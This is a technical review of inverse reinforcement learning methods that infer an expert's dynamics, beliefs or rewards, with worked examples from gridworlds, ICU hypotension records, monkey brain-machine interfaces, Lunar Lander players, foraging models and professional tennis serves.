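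Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, did this by drawing models at random and redrawing the parts that failed. They also assumed that the observer already had the expert's full policy. The current version works from demonstrations alone, and a simple draw-and-discard procedure would reject nearly every model. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead, which moves through the space of models like a ball rolling over a landscape where the low ground represents probable models. When the ball crosses a constraint, the sampler reflects its momentum $m$ off the boundary:

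$$m\;\leftarrow\;m-2(m\cdot n)\,n$$

Here $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The sampler starts from the quadratic program's solution, so that it begins among the permitted models, and it rejects only 20% to 60% of its proposals. It also applies the exact constraints by recomputing $V^{\pi}$ for each model. However, sampling takes longer than solving the quadratic programs. In one set of gridworld experiments, it took more than four hours on average, while the quadratic programs took about four seconds.

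The observer chooses actions by finding the best policy for each of 5,000 sampled models and averaging those policies. The averaged policy can favour one acceptable action over another even though the expert treated them as equals. One test used a 15-state world where the 2023 expert had several acceptable actions in six states. With 300 recorded episodes, the averaged policy fell short of the best possible values by a total of 8.8, compared with 9.4 for the expert. With 15 episodes, the averaged policy was no better than the expert.

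### Experiments in simulated worlds and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the top right. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, or 5 on certain squares, and one move in five slips. They also built ten random worlds with 15 states and five actions, in which each action can lead to five randomly chosen states and the rewards fall steadily from state 1 to state 15.

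The demonstrations cover a selected share of the states, with several outcomes sampled for every acceptable action in each. This suits the method very well because the data for those states contain all the acceptable actions and no others, so a missing action is always a bad one. In real records, a good action may be missing by chance.

The hospital data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a medical centre in Boston. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive care admissions of adults with low blood pressure, which gave about 100,000 transitions. They sorted patients into 36 states according to blood pressure, oxygen, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and level of consciousness. The four actions were to give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The reward started at 60 and lost 10 for each step by which oxygen, blood pressure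 or creatinine fell into a worse category. An action counted as acceptable in a state if clinicians took it at least 5% of the time when a patient was in that state.

The comparison methods were the frequency estimate, the Bayesian distribution without constraints, and the maximum-entropy method of Herman and colleagues, which fits the dynamics to the outcomes and to softmax choices together. Each method was also tested with a new reward. In the gridworld, the penalty squares moved. In the random worlds, the ranking of states from best to worst was reversed. In intensive care, the new reward ignored oxygen. The table gives the share of states in which the planned action was acceptable. The simulated experts had several acceptable actions in about 40% of states. For the hospital data, $\epsilon$ was 5.

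| Method | Gridworld: original reward | Gridworld: new reward | Random worlds: original reward | Random worlds: new reward | Intensive care: original reward | Intensive care: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian, no constraints | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
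| Inverse Transition Learning | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian version | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The expert's choices clearly carry information that the frequencies lack, since every method that uses them beats the frequency estimate under the original reward. Inverse Transition Learning's advantage over the maximum-entropy method is less consistent. In the gridworld, the two point estimates score the same, although the quadratic programs took about a third of a second and the maximum-entropy method took about two minutes. Benac and colleagues stress the worst cases, where gradient-based fitting can get stuck. In the worst 1% of gridworld datasets, the policy from Inverse Transition Learning earned 104, against 56 for maximum entropy. Over the worst 5%, the two were nearly equal, at 110 against 109.

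The perfect score in intensive care is weaker evidence than it looks, because the constraints exclude any model under which a planner would choose an action outside the clinicians' list, and the score measures only whether the planner chooses from that list. Benac and colleagues had already given this explanation for a 100% score in the 2023 experiments. Behaviour cloning would do equally well in these states, because it repeats what the clinicians did. The constraints do not identify the best action on the list, and the score for choosing that action was only 0.51, against 0.33 for the frequency estimate.

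### Better decisions, similar dynamics

In the simulated worlds, where the true transition model is known, Benac and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the learned and true probabilities over all states and actions. For the gridworld, the total was 141 with the frequency estimate and 137 with Inverse Transition Learning, an improvement of 3%. The gridworld has 100 state-action pairs, and each can add at most 2 to the total, so a model with no overlap with the truth would score 200. In the random worlds, the total fell from 111 to 102, or 8%.

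The Bayesian version made even less difference to this measure. Its gridworld total was 159, compared with 160 for the Bayesian distribution without constraints. Both are higher than the frequency estimate's 141, probably because single draws from a vague distribution scatter widely around their average.

The share of acceptable decisions in the random worlds rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while the model came only slightly closer to the true dynamics. This can happen because each constraint limits the average value of the states that an action leads to, and very different outcomes can have the same average. For example, a drug that the agent avoids might leave every patient slightly worse, or it might cure half of them and badly harm the rest. If both possibilities have the same average value, they satisfy the same constraints.

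In the hospital data, clinicians never gave fluids alone to patients in one state, which combined low blood pressure with poor oxygen and very high creatinine. The frequency estimate for that treatment is therefore uniform over all 36 states. The maximum-entropy method put all the probability on a single next state, which Benac and colleagues call unrealistic. Inverse Transition Learning gave probabilities close to uniform, with the highest on states in which blood pressure or creatinine improved or the patient stayed the same. These probabilities reflect the lack of data better than certainty about one outcome does. However, even this mild ranking can't be checked against the data, which contain no record of the treatment in that state.

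### New rewards

A new reward is a better test than the original, because repeating the expert's actions is no longer enough. In the gridworld, the Bayesian version chose an acceptable action in 64% of states after the penalty squares moved, compared with 50% for maximum entropy. However, the goal stayed in the same corner, so much of what the expert's behaviour revealed about the route was still useful.

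The random worlds are harder. Inverse Transition Learning scored 0.50, while the frequency estimate and maximum entropy both scored 0.46, each with a spread of 0.12 to 0.13. The Bayesian version scored lower, at 0.38. With a perfectly optimal expert, Inverse Transition Learning's lead shrank further, as it scored 0.39 against 0.37 for maximum entropy and 0.36 for the frequency estimate.

A likely reason is that the constraints establish only that the actions the expert avoided were worse than the expert's choice, without ranking them. When the rewards reverse, actions that used to lead to poor states become attractive, and the planner has to pick the one that leads to the poorest. The frequency estimate performs almost as well by accident. It treats every untried action as leading to a random state, which is better than anything the expert did once the states the expert aimed for become the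 worst ones.

The hospital result, 0.97 against 0.68 and 0.58, is by far the most impressive of the three and also the hardest to interpret. The score depends on knowing which actions are acceptable under the new reward. In the simulated worlds, these can be worked out from the true dynamics, but nobody knows the true dynamics for patients in intensive care. Clinicians' behaviour can be used instead under the original reward, but no clinician was treating patients according to the new one. Benac and colleagues do not define the score for this case in the main text or the appendix.

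They repeated the analysis with $\epsilon$ set to 10 and 15, and the frequency estimate scored 0.58 each time. If the list of acceptable actions had come from a model with tolerance $\epsilon$, tripling the tolerance should have changed the list. We would expect a constant score if the list was again the set of treatments that clinicians had used. If so, the 0.97 shows that a plan for the new reward nearly always stays with familiar treatments, but it is no evidence about unfamiliar ones. Staying with familiar treatments would also be easy under the new reward, because blood pressure and creatinine count exactly as before.

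The comparison with maximum entropy is also unstable. That method scored 0.68, 0.16 and 0.31 across the three analyses, although $\epsilon$ plays no part in how it fits the dynamics. Inverse Transition Learning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. The variation in maximum entropy's scores supports the claim that gradient-based fitting is unreliable, but it also means the size of the gap depends on the run. Benac and colleagues chose $\epsilon=5$ partly by checking how well their method matched acceptable actions under the new reward on a separate validation set.

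They also propose a way to predict when a new reward will lead to poor performance. An observer plans for one sampled model, tests the plan in another, and averages the loss in value over all such pairs. This average, called the Bayesian regret, is high when the sampled models lead to different plans. The observer can calculate it without knowing the true dynamics. In the simulated worlds, higher regret went with worse performance.

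The hospital results are mixed. At $\epsilon=5$, the Bayesian version had higher regret for the new reward (2.80) than for the original (2.49), consistent with its lower score on the new reward. At $\epsilon=10$, its regret was lower for the new reward (0.44) than for the original (0.55), even though its score on the new reward was still lower. The same happened at $\epsilon=15$. This mismatch may be partly due to the new reward's narrower range, which shrinks every loss measured in its units.

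### When the reward or the expert is wrong

The method depends on a correct reward, and clinical goals are harder to write down than the opening argument suggests. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez call defining a reward a "key impediment" to real applications with limited data. Doshi-Velez also co-authored the work on Inverse Transition Learning. In *Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2022) start from the same difficulty in healthcare and infer the clinicians' reward instead.

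It is easier to agree that low blood pressure is bad than to say how much kidney function is worth risking to correct it. The hospital reward gives one step the same weight in each of its three readings, and Benac and colleagues accept that other formulas could be just as valid.

An error in the reward distorts the inferred dynamics, just as an error in the dynamics distorts an inferred cost, as when the map of Nottingham led to a learned cost that favoured a gate. The hospital reward depends only on the patient's state, so it doesn't penalise any treatment directly. Suppose doctors avoid a drug because of a side effect that none of the readings capture. The constraints would then require the learned model to predict that the drug leads to worse oxygen, blood pressure or creatinine, even if it improves all three.

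In the experiments described above, Benac and colleagues give the method the full reward. They leave inferring the reward and dynamics together to future work, although doing so might seem to remove the problem.

The expert also has to be nearly optimal under the real dynamics. If doctors avoid a useful treatment because they wrongly believe it is harmful, the method will wrongly infer that it harms patients. Doctors also disagree with each other. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a way to find the situations in which clinicians treat low blood pressure very differently. The 5% rule handles such disagreement crudely. It counts a treatment given 6% of the time as about equal to one given 80% of the time, but counts one given 4% of the time as clearly worse than both.

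Some of the disagreement may come from how the model describes patients. The method works only with a finite list of states that the observer can see in full, so Benac and colleagues had to sort continuous readings into categories, with every average blood pressure below 70 in the same one. A doctor who gives fluids at 68 and adds a drug at 45 would then appear to use two interchangeable treatments for one condition, and the constraints would force the treatments to have nearly equal value.

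## The case for inferring what the agent believes about the dynamics

When doctors avoid a drug because of a mistaken belief, Inverse Transition Learning leads to a false conclusion about the drug. Other researchers try to infer the belief itself. They assume the agent acts sensibly on beliefs about the world that may be false, and they infer those beliefs first and the goal afterwards.

The order matters because a false belief can look like a strange preference. Suppose a new traveller at the fork takes the ford on 88% of trips. The ford must then be worth 2 more than the road, so $10p-c=10$. An observer who plugs in the real success rate of 0.8 gets $c=-2$ and concludes that this traveller enjoys wading through rivers. But if the traveller believes the ford never fails, then $c=0$, and the traveller doesn't mind getting wet.

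These explanations lead to different predictions about what the traveller will do after seeing an accurate record of failed crossings. An observer who has inferred a love of wading expects no change, while one who has inferred the false belief expects the ford's value to drop to 8, the same as the road's, and the traveller to start using each route half the time.

### A cursor driven by brain activity

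*Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) studies a monkey that steered a cursor through a brain-machine interface, which converts recorded brain activity into movement. Visual feedback reaches the brain late, so the monkey has to steer by predicting where the cursor is now. If the monkey is wrong about how its brain activity moves the cursor, its prediction will be wrong too.

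Golub and colleagues fitted a probabilistic model of this process with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the parameters that produce them. They jointly estimated the monkey's internal model, its moment-by-moment predictions and the feedback delay. The inferred model differed from the cursor's real dynamics and explained the neural commands significantly better than those dynamics.

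A follow-up with two rhesus monkeys measured how much the difference matters. In Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, the cursor's state $x_t$ consists of its position and velocity, and $u_t$ is the activity of tens of neurons in the motor cortex. The real dynamics are

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t+d$$

The researchers chose $A$, $B$ and $d$ themselves, so they knew the real dynamics exactly, which nobody does for an arm. They assumed that the monkey's beliefs have the same form with different numbers:

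$$\tilde x_t=\tilde A\tilde x_{t-1}+\tilde Bu_t+\tilde d$$

The visual delay was about 100 milliseconds for one monkey and 133 for the other, or three and four time steps. At each step, the method starts from the last cursor state the monkey could have seen and applies the believed equation once for each command issued since. This gives a predicted position $\tilde p_t$ and velocity $\tilde v_t$. The method then assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target $G$ from the predicted position, so that

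$$G\approx\tilde p_t+k\,\tilde v_t\qquad\text{for some }k>0$$

The algorithm looks for the values of $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde d$ that best satisfy this condition. Golub and colleagues measured error as the angle by which a movement would have missed the target. On held-out trials, the inferred beliefs explained about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Under the inferred model, the monkey's commands pointed at the target even on some trials where the cursor wandered as if the monkey had lost interest.

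The method assumes that the monkeys aim well, so it will tend to find that they do. The result for speed is a useful check because the condition above leaves $k$ free and so assumes nothing about how fast the monkey wants to move. The inferred model implied that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor steadier before each movement, and to move it faster afterwards, than they actually did, and both intentions suit the task.

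Golub and colleagues also tested two explanations in which the monkeys' beliefs were accurate. One was that the monkeys couldn't produce the brain activity needed for some directions, but the gaps between the directions they produced were typically under a quarter of a degree. The other was that random variation in the neurons had distorted correct commands. When the researchers simulated this distortion, the resulting commands fitted the real dynamics better than the inferred dynamics, the opposite of what they had found in the monkeys.

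The evidence depended heavily on the neural recordings. When Golub and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the cursor's movements alone, it no longer explained the errors. Many patterns of brain activity produce the same cursor movement, and the differences between them contained most of the information about what the monkey intended. Someone watching a driver or a doctor has no such recordings and needs another source of information.

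### Practice tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues instead have the user perform several tasks, each with its own known reward $r_i$. The action values $Q_i$ differ from task to task, but the believed dynamics $P_A$ are the same throughout. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, searches for a $P_A$ that makes the user's actions likely in all the tasks at once.

The softmax choice rule connects actions to action values, and the soft Bellman equation connects action values to beliefs. For each state and action, the soft Bellman error measures how far a proposed $Q_i$ is from the value that $P_A$ implies:

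$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P_A(s'|s,a)\big[r_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

The reward here may also depend on the next state, as it does when a crash carries a penalty. Ideally the algorithm would maximise the probability of the user's actions while keeping every $\delta_i$ at exactly zero. Reddy and colleagues approximate this by minimising

$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi_i(a|s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

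The first sum covers the recorded actions and the second covers all states and actions. Without the second term, the algorithm could choose any action values that fit the behaviour, and $P_A$ would not constrain them. The constant $\rho$ sets how strongly the action values must agree with a single set of beliefs. When there are too many states to list, the algorithm checks the error at a sample of states reached by a random policy and assumes that the user expects each action to have one definite result.

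The formula leaves out the recorded outcomes of the user's actions, and it does not guarantee a unique answer. With only one task, the behaviour fits a model in which whichever key the user presses leads straight to the target. Having many targets and only a few keys rules this out, because no key can lead straight to every target.

Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs with what they call an action intent prior. It assumes that the user expects the result of some real action, but perhaps not the one they chose:

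$$P_A(s'|s,a)=\sum_{a^{\text{int}}}P(s'|s,a^{\text{int}})\,f(a^{\text{int}}|s,a)$$

Here $P$ is the real dynamics and $f$ is the probability that someone who takes action $a$ wants the effect of $a^{\text{int}}$. For example, a user who presses "left" may expect to move down but cannot expect to jump across the screen.

### Simulated users with mistaken beliefs

The first test used a grid of 49 squares, each the target in one task. Reddy and colleagues simulated users who had the four direction keys mixed up, and collected 1,000 demonstrations per task. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. They were easier to recover when the user mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square. The action intent prior helped in the first case but had mixed effects in the second.

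Another simulated user had to move an object across a plane to a target. The keys controlled the object's acceleration, but the user believed they controlled its velocity and that the object had no inertia. The user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm recovered both mistaken beliefs. It estimated that the user believed none of the object's velocity carried over to the next step, when in reality all of it did.

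An observer who knows the user's beliefs can help without knowing the goal. When the user takes action $a^h$, the system works out which next state the user expects and picks the real action most likely to bring it about:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_A(\cdot|s,a^h)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the user presses "left" and expects to move down, the system moves down. The system infers only a single step, so it can correct the move without learning where the user is heading.

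To infer the user's goal, Reddy and colleagues used maximum causal entropy inference with the inferred beliefs. The believed dynamics replace the real ones in the backward pass, which predicts the user's choices, while the real dynamics still determine where those choices lead. On the grid, the standard method, which assumes that users know what the keys do, failed to learn their rewards. With the inferred beliefs, it learned rewards accurate enough for a planner to perform well on the users' true goals. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

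One of the three conference reviewers of the paper by Reddy and colleagues thought the comparison with the standard method was unfair because the two methods make different assumptions about the user. The simulations do favour the new method, since the simulated users have exactly the kind of false belief it is designed to find. They show that the correction works when such a belief explains the user's behaviour, but they can't show whether it explains the behaviour of real people.

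### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three engines to land a craft between two flags without crashing or flying off the screen. The flags could stand in nine places, each a separate task, and each player made five unassisted attempts at every task. The game's physics depend on seven settings, such as engine power and game speed. The algorithm estimated how well each of 100 random combinations of these settings explained the way people played.

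Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. People played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, which would also make the forces weaker. Reddy and colleagues noticed that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground. The system then used the inferred physics to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, and chose the engines to match.

Everyone played 45 rounds with this assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. With assistance they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less, and both differences were significant ($p<0.0001$). The craft flew 30% more slowly on average. Players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it stable. They also rated several statements on a seven-point scale, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75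 to 5.25.

These results show that the assistance helped, but they are weaker evidence that the players held false beliefs about gravity or speed. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also do better in a slower game, and would play as though the game were slower than it is. One reviewer asked whether a user who knows the controls might still play badly for lack of time to choose the right action. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so it cannot separate the benefit of correcting a belief from the benefit of a craft that is easier to fly.

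To help players who started with the assisted rounds, Reddy and colleagues used a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. They then compared it with a model fitted to each player's own attempts, and the two agreed. So the players all seem to have shared one misconception about the game's speed. That is possible, since people share many intuitions about physics, but human reaction times would also produce the same result in everyone.

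Reddy and colleagues partly accept the point. They suggest that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much effort. It makes little difference to the assistance whether the player believes the simplified version or only plans with it. The difference matters more for predicting what the player would do with more time to think, or after someone explained the physics.

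The study also did not test whether correcting for beliefs reveals what people want. Another reviewer suggested giving the players a different goal in the same game, such as hovering, to see whether the method could infer it. The published paper does not include this experiment, and its evidence on inferring rewards comes entirely from simulated users on the grid.

### Foraging for hidden food

In the fork, grid and Lunar Lander examples, the agent can see its situation. An animal looking for food often can't, so it has to estimate where the food is from what it has seen and how it thinks food comes and goes. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) extends the approach to such agents. The method assumes that the animal may be mistaken about the world and may also have unusual costs, and it estimates both the animal's beliefs and its costs.

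Their task has two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each, at rates the experimenter sets, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there now. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. Walking and pressing have costs, and resting has a small reward.

The animal's belief $b(s)$ is the probability it assigns to each possible state. After taking action $a$ and seeing a hint $o$, it updates the belief using its own idea of the dynamics and of how reliable the hints are:

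$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P_A(o|s',a)\sum_sP_A(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

A mistake about how often food returns affects everything the animal later believes about the boxes. *Inverse Rational Control* infers both this kind of mistake and the changing beliefs that follow from it. By contrast, the formula in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers only an agent's goal and its beliefs about the current state. Because the formula contains a single transition model, it allows an agent to be wrong about its situation but not about what its actions do.

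A simplified case shows how beliefs and costs can be confused. Suppose food is worth 10, pressing the button costs 5, and the animal presses as soon as it thinks food is at least 50% likely. We can ignore the coloured light, later visits and the chance that food disappears. An animal that has just emptied a box and expects food to return with probability 0.1 per step will wait seven steps. If it expects food to return with probability 0.2 per step, it will wait four. But an animal that waits four steps may instead believe the probability is 0.1 and have a pressing cost of about 3.

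Wu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the animal understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about a few numbers. Their algorithm, again a form of expectation-maximisation, estimates those numbers and the costs from the actions and the hints. It recovered the beliefs and rewards of simulated foragers. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* later extended the method to continuous movement and to animals whose senses add noise that the experimenter cannot observe. The extended method first trains one artificial agent to act well under every combination of beliefs and rewards in the chosen family, then searches for the combination that makes the observed actions most likely.

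Both papers call an agent rational if its actions are the best available under its own model of the world, even if that model is flawed. Their tests use simulated agents that are rational in this sense, so the results do not establish that real animals are.

### What tennis servers believe

Professional tennis offers real behaviour with high stakes and an obvious goal. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies how players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. The server wins a service game by being first to reach at least four points with a lead of at least two. The dynamics are the chances that a serve lands in and that the server then wins the rally. These chances may depend on the score and on the direction of recent serves.

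If both players chose perfectly, every serve direction would give the server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server could gain by using the best direction more often. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the elite players they analysed. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions optimally, provided Djokovic didn't adapt. Gains this large are possible because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games instead of 50%.

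To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues inferred the probabilities that would make the players' choices sensible and compared them with the probabilities estimated from recorded points. They did this under three assumptions about how far ahead servers look:

| What the server tries to win | How well it explains the choices |
|---|---|
| The whole service game | Nearly always rejected, because the server would have to be too pessimistic about the chances of success |
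| The current point | Best fit in most cases |
| The current serve | Usually rejected, because players serve differently when they have a second serve in reserve |

Under the best-fitting assumption, the players responded almost optimally to their beliefs and would have gained very little by looking further ahead. But their beliefs were wrong, so Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the lost games to mistakes about the players' strengths and weaknesses rather than to an inability to optimise.

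This is the best evidence from experienced people that false beliefs can explain poor choices, but the beliefs inferred from the same serves depend on whether the player is assumed to think about the whole game or only the current point. Rawat and Rust point to winning the game as the known reward, but the model that fits best replaces it with winning the point.

Economists also disagree about whether there is much error to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves from 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions. Anderson and colleagues respond that earlier tests treated each point as a separate game, and that the differences become clear only when the model includes the score and the effects of previous serves.

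### Habits, practice and known goals

A habit, like a short horizon, can look like a false belief because the method can adjust only beliefs. A traveller who always takes the ford because their parents did might know that it often fails, but the method would still infer that the traveller believes the ford is safe.

Changing the goal can help to distinguish a belief from a habit. Someone who believes the ford is safe should use it to reach any destination across the river but not one on the near side, whereas someone acting from habit may wade in anyway. Lunar Lander's nine tasks are too similar for this test. They vary only in where the flags are, so a player with a habit of braking late would brake late in all nine.

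Beliefs also change with experience. Golub and colleagues changed how some of one monkey's neurons moved the cursor, then restored the original settings. The monkey's beliefs, estimated from a moving window of 48 trials, shifted gradually towards the new dynamics and then back towards the old ones. The direction of these shifts is what we would expect if the method was tracking beliefs, although a habit might also fade with practice.

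The same experiment suggests when an observer can treat an agent's beliefs as fixed. Before the change, the monkey hit nearly every target, and its beliefs were stable but still wrong. Reddy and colleagues assume such stability, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it hard to control. If the person is a beginner, a model of their beliefs inferred in the first hour might be out of date by the second.

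The requirement for known goals is harder to avoid. An experimenter can choose the target in a laboratory, but one of Reddy and colleagues' reviewers asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a specified reward in a real application. Even in Lunar Lander, the assumed reward included penalties for speed and tilt as well as for crashing. A player who cared less about speed than the reward function implied would fly faster than was optimal under it. The algorithm could attribute the extra speed to a belief that the game was slow, which is the belief it did infer.

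The algorithm can in principle also run when the rewards are unknown, but Reddy and colleagues report that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

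## The case for estimating cost and dynamics together

Inverse Transition Learning requires a known reward, and Reddy and colleagues' method requires at least a few tasks with known goals. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the dynamics usually estimates the dynamics first, by counting recorded transitions, and then holds that estimate fixed while inferring the reward. Herman and colleagues argue that this wastes data and biases the inferred reward. An expert chooses actions based on where they lead, so how often it takes each action is evidence about the dynamics that transition counts leave out. The counts also give unreliable estimates for actions the expert rarely takes, but the second stage treats those estimates as correct.

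Herman (2020), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a person who shows a new household robot how to carry things to the couch. The person always goes around the carpet because the robot moves more slowly on it. The demonstrations contain no steps on the carpet, so the robot can't estimate its speed there by counting observed transitions. If it assumes that it moves equally fast everywhere, it will conclude that people want it to stay close to the walls and windows. A robot that estimates the reward and the dynamics together can also consider that the carpet may slow it down.

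Considering both explanations does not settle which is right. In Herman's smallest example, which has two states, action $a$ leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 2/3, and the expert cannot return. The expert always takes $a$ and never tries the alternative, $b$. The expert may want to reach state 2, if $b$ is less likely than $a$ to lead there, or may want to stay in state 1, if $b$ is more likely than $a$ to lead out of it. In an informal survey, most people assumed that the expert wanted to reach state 2.

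Herman ran both methods on 5,000 sets of demonstrations from this example. The demonstrations contained no data on $b$, so the two-stage method assigned it a 50% chance of leading to state 2. Because this was lower than the chance for $a$, the method always inferred that the expert wanted state 2. The joint method started from random reward weights and found one explanation in some runs and the other in the rest.

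The explanation in which the expert wants to stay in state 1 fitted slightly worse, and Herman suggests that such a difference might indicate which explanation is more likely. But the difference may arise because Herman's fit penalised large reward weights. Action $b$'s probability of leading out of state 1 can exceed $a$'s by at most 1/3, but can fall below it by up to 2/3. To choose $a$ so consistently, an expert who wants to stay therefore needs a stronger preference than one who wants to leave, and so larger reward weights.

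### A likelihood with three sets of parameters

Herman and colleagues describe the reward with weights $\theta_R$, the believed dynamics $P_A$ with parameters $\theta_A$, and the real dynamics $P$ with parameters $\theta_T$. Their algorithm fits the choice and outcome terms in each demonstration's log-probability by adjusting all three sets to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

The outcome term is easy to differentiate. The choice term is harder, because a change in one belief alters the value of every action that might lead to the affected state. Under the softmax choice rule, the gradient for any parameter $\theta_i$ is

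$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a|s)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

A change makes the expert's action more probable if it raises the value of that action by more than it raises the average. The gradient of the action value itself has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial r(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial P_A(s'|s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_A(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\frac{\partial Q(s',a')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

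The first part is the effect on the immediate reward, which is zero for a belief parameter. The second is the effect of shifting probability between next states, weighted by their values, and it is zero for a reward weight. The last part carries both effects back from later steps.

The algorithm starts with an estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions. In each round, it solves the soft Bellman equation for the current reward and beliefs, and uses the softmax rule to get a policy. It then solves the equation above for the gradients of the action values, sums the results over the demonstrations, adds the gradient of the outcome term, and moves the parameters a small step along the total gradient. Herman and colleagues prove that the equations for the action values and for their gradients each have a single solution, which repeated substitution will find. They do not prove that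 gradient ascent reaches the best parameters, and the two-state example shows that it can end at different parameter values.

Economists had used much the same likelihood since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust call the product of choice and transition probabilities the full likelihood. They describe the nested fixed point algorithm, in which an outer loop adjusts the parameters and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each new guess. Their formula uses a single transition model for both the agent's beliefs and the actual dynamics, while Herman and colleagues allow the two to differ.

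### When choices improve the estimate of the dynamics

But if $\theta_A$ and $\theta_T$ are separate, the recorded outcomes affect only the estimate of the real dynamics, and the choices affect only the estimates of the reward and the expert's beliefs. Herman notes that only a prior could then link the two sets of dynamics. The choices can make up for missing transitions only if the observer assumes that the expert's beliefs are true or nearly true.

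Even then, the choices may add no information about $p$. Suppose nine of the traveller's 12 crossings at the ford succeed, and the observer assumes that the traveller knows the real odds. The two-stage method estimates $p=0.75$ and then sets the cost to 1.5, so that $10p-c=6$. Joint estimation gives the same answer. For any value of $p$, the observer can choose a cost that fits the traveller's choices perfectly, so the choices never move the estimate of $p$ away from the recorded frequency.

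The same is true in larger problems if the reward can take any value for each state and action. Joint estimation helps when the reward is too simple to explain every choice by itself. In the household example, a reward that depends only on the time taken to reach the couch can explain the detour only if the carpet is slow. If the reward can also include a liking for walls, the detour no longer shows that the carpet is slow.

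### Navigation on satellite maps

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a satellite image divided into a 20-by-20 grid. A simulated expert could move in four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went to the left or right of the intended direction. In the forest, a move succeeded only 30% of the time, and the expert otherwise ended up in another neighbouring square or stayed put. The expert therefore had to choose between short routes through the trees and longer, more reliable ones around them.

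The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of a square, which favoured roads, and one for reaching the goal. The dynamics had 45 parameters, from nine models with five possible outcomes each. Each of the four moves had its own model in each type of terrain, and staying put had a single model. This case favours joint estimation because two weights cannot make just any dynamics fit the expert's choices in 400 squares. All forest squares also share the same models, so a detour around one wood helps estimate the dynamics in the others.

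Herman and colleagues compared the joint method with maximum causal entropy inference and relative entropy inference, both of which used a fixed estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions. The joint method assigned a higher probability to new demonstrations than either of the other methods, and its transition model and policy were closer to the true ones. Its advantage in predicting demonstrations was statistically significant when the methods learned from more than three demonstrations.

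The relative entropy method did worst, but it could not use its main strength, sampling from the real system. Herman and colleagues allowed only expert demonstrations, so they generated the samples from the estimated dynamics. The comparison with maximum causal entropy is fairer, since that method differs from the joint one mainly in leaving the dynamics fixed.

They also transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image, with the woods and roads in different places, and computed a new policy for it. The joint method again predicted the true expert's behaviour best, with a significant advantage when it had learned from more than 12 demonstrations. The test changed the layout but kept the same rules of movement and the same two reward weights.

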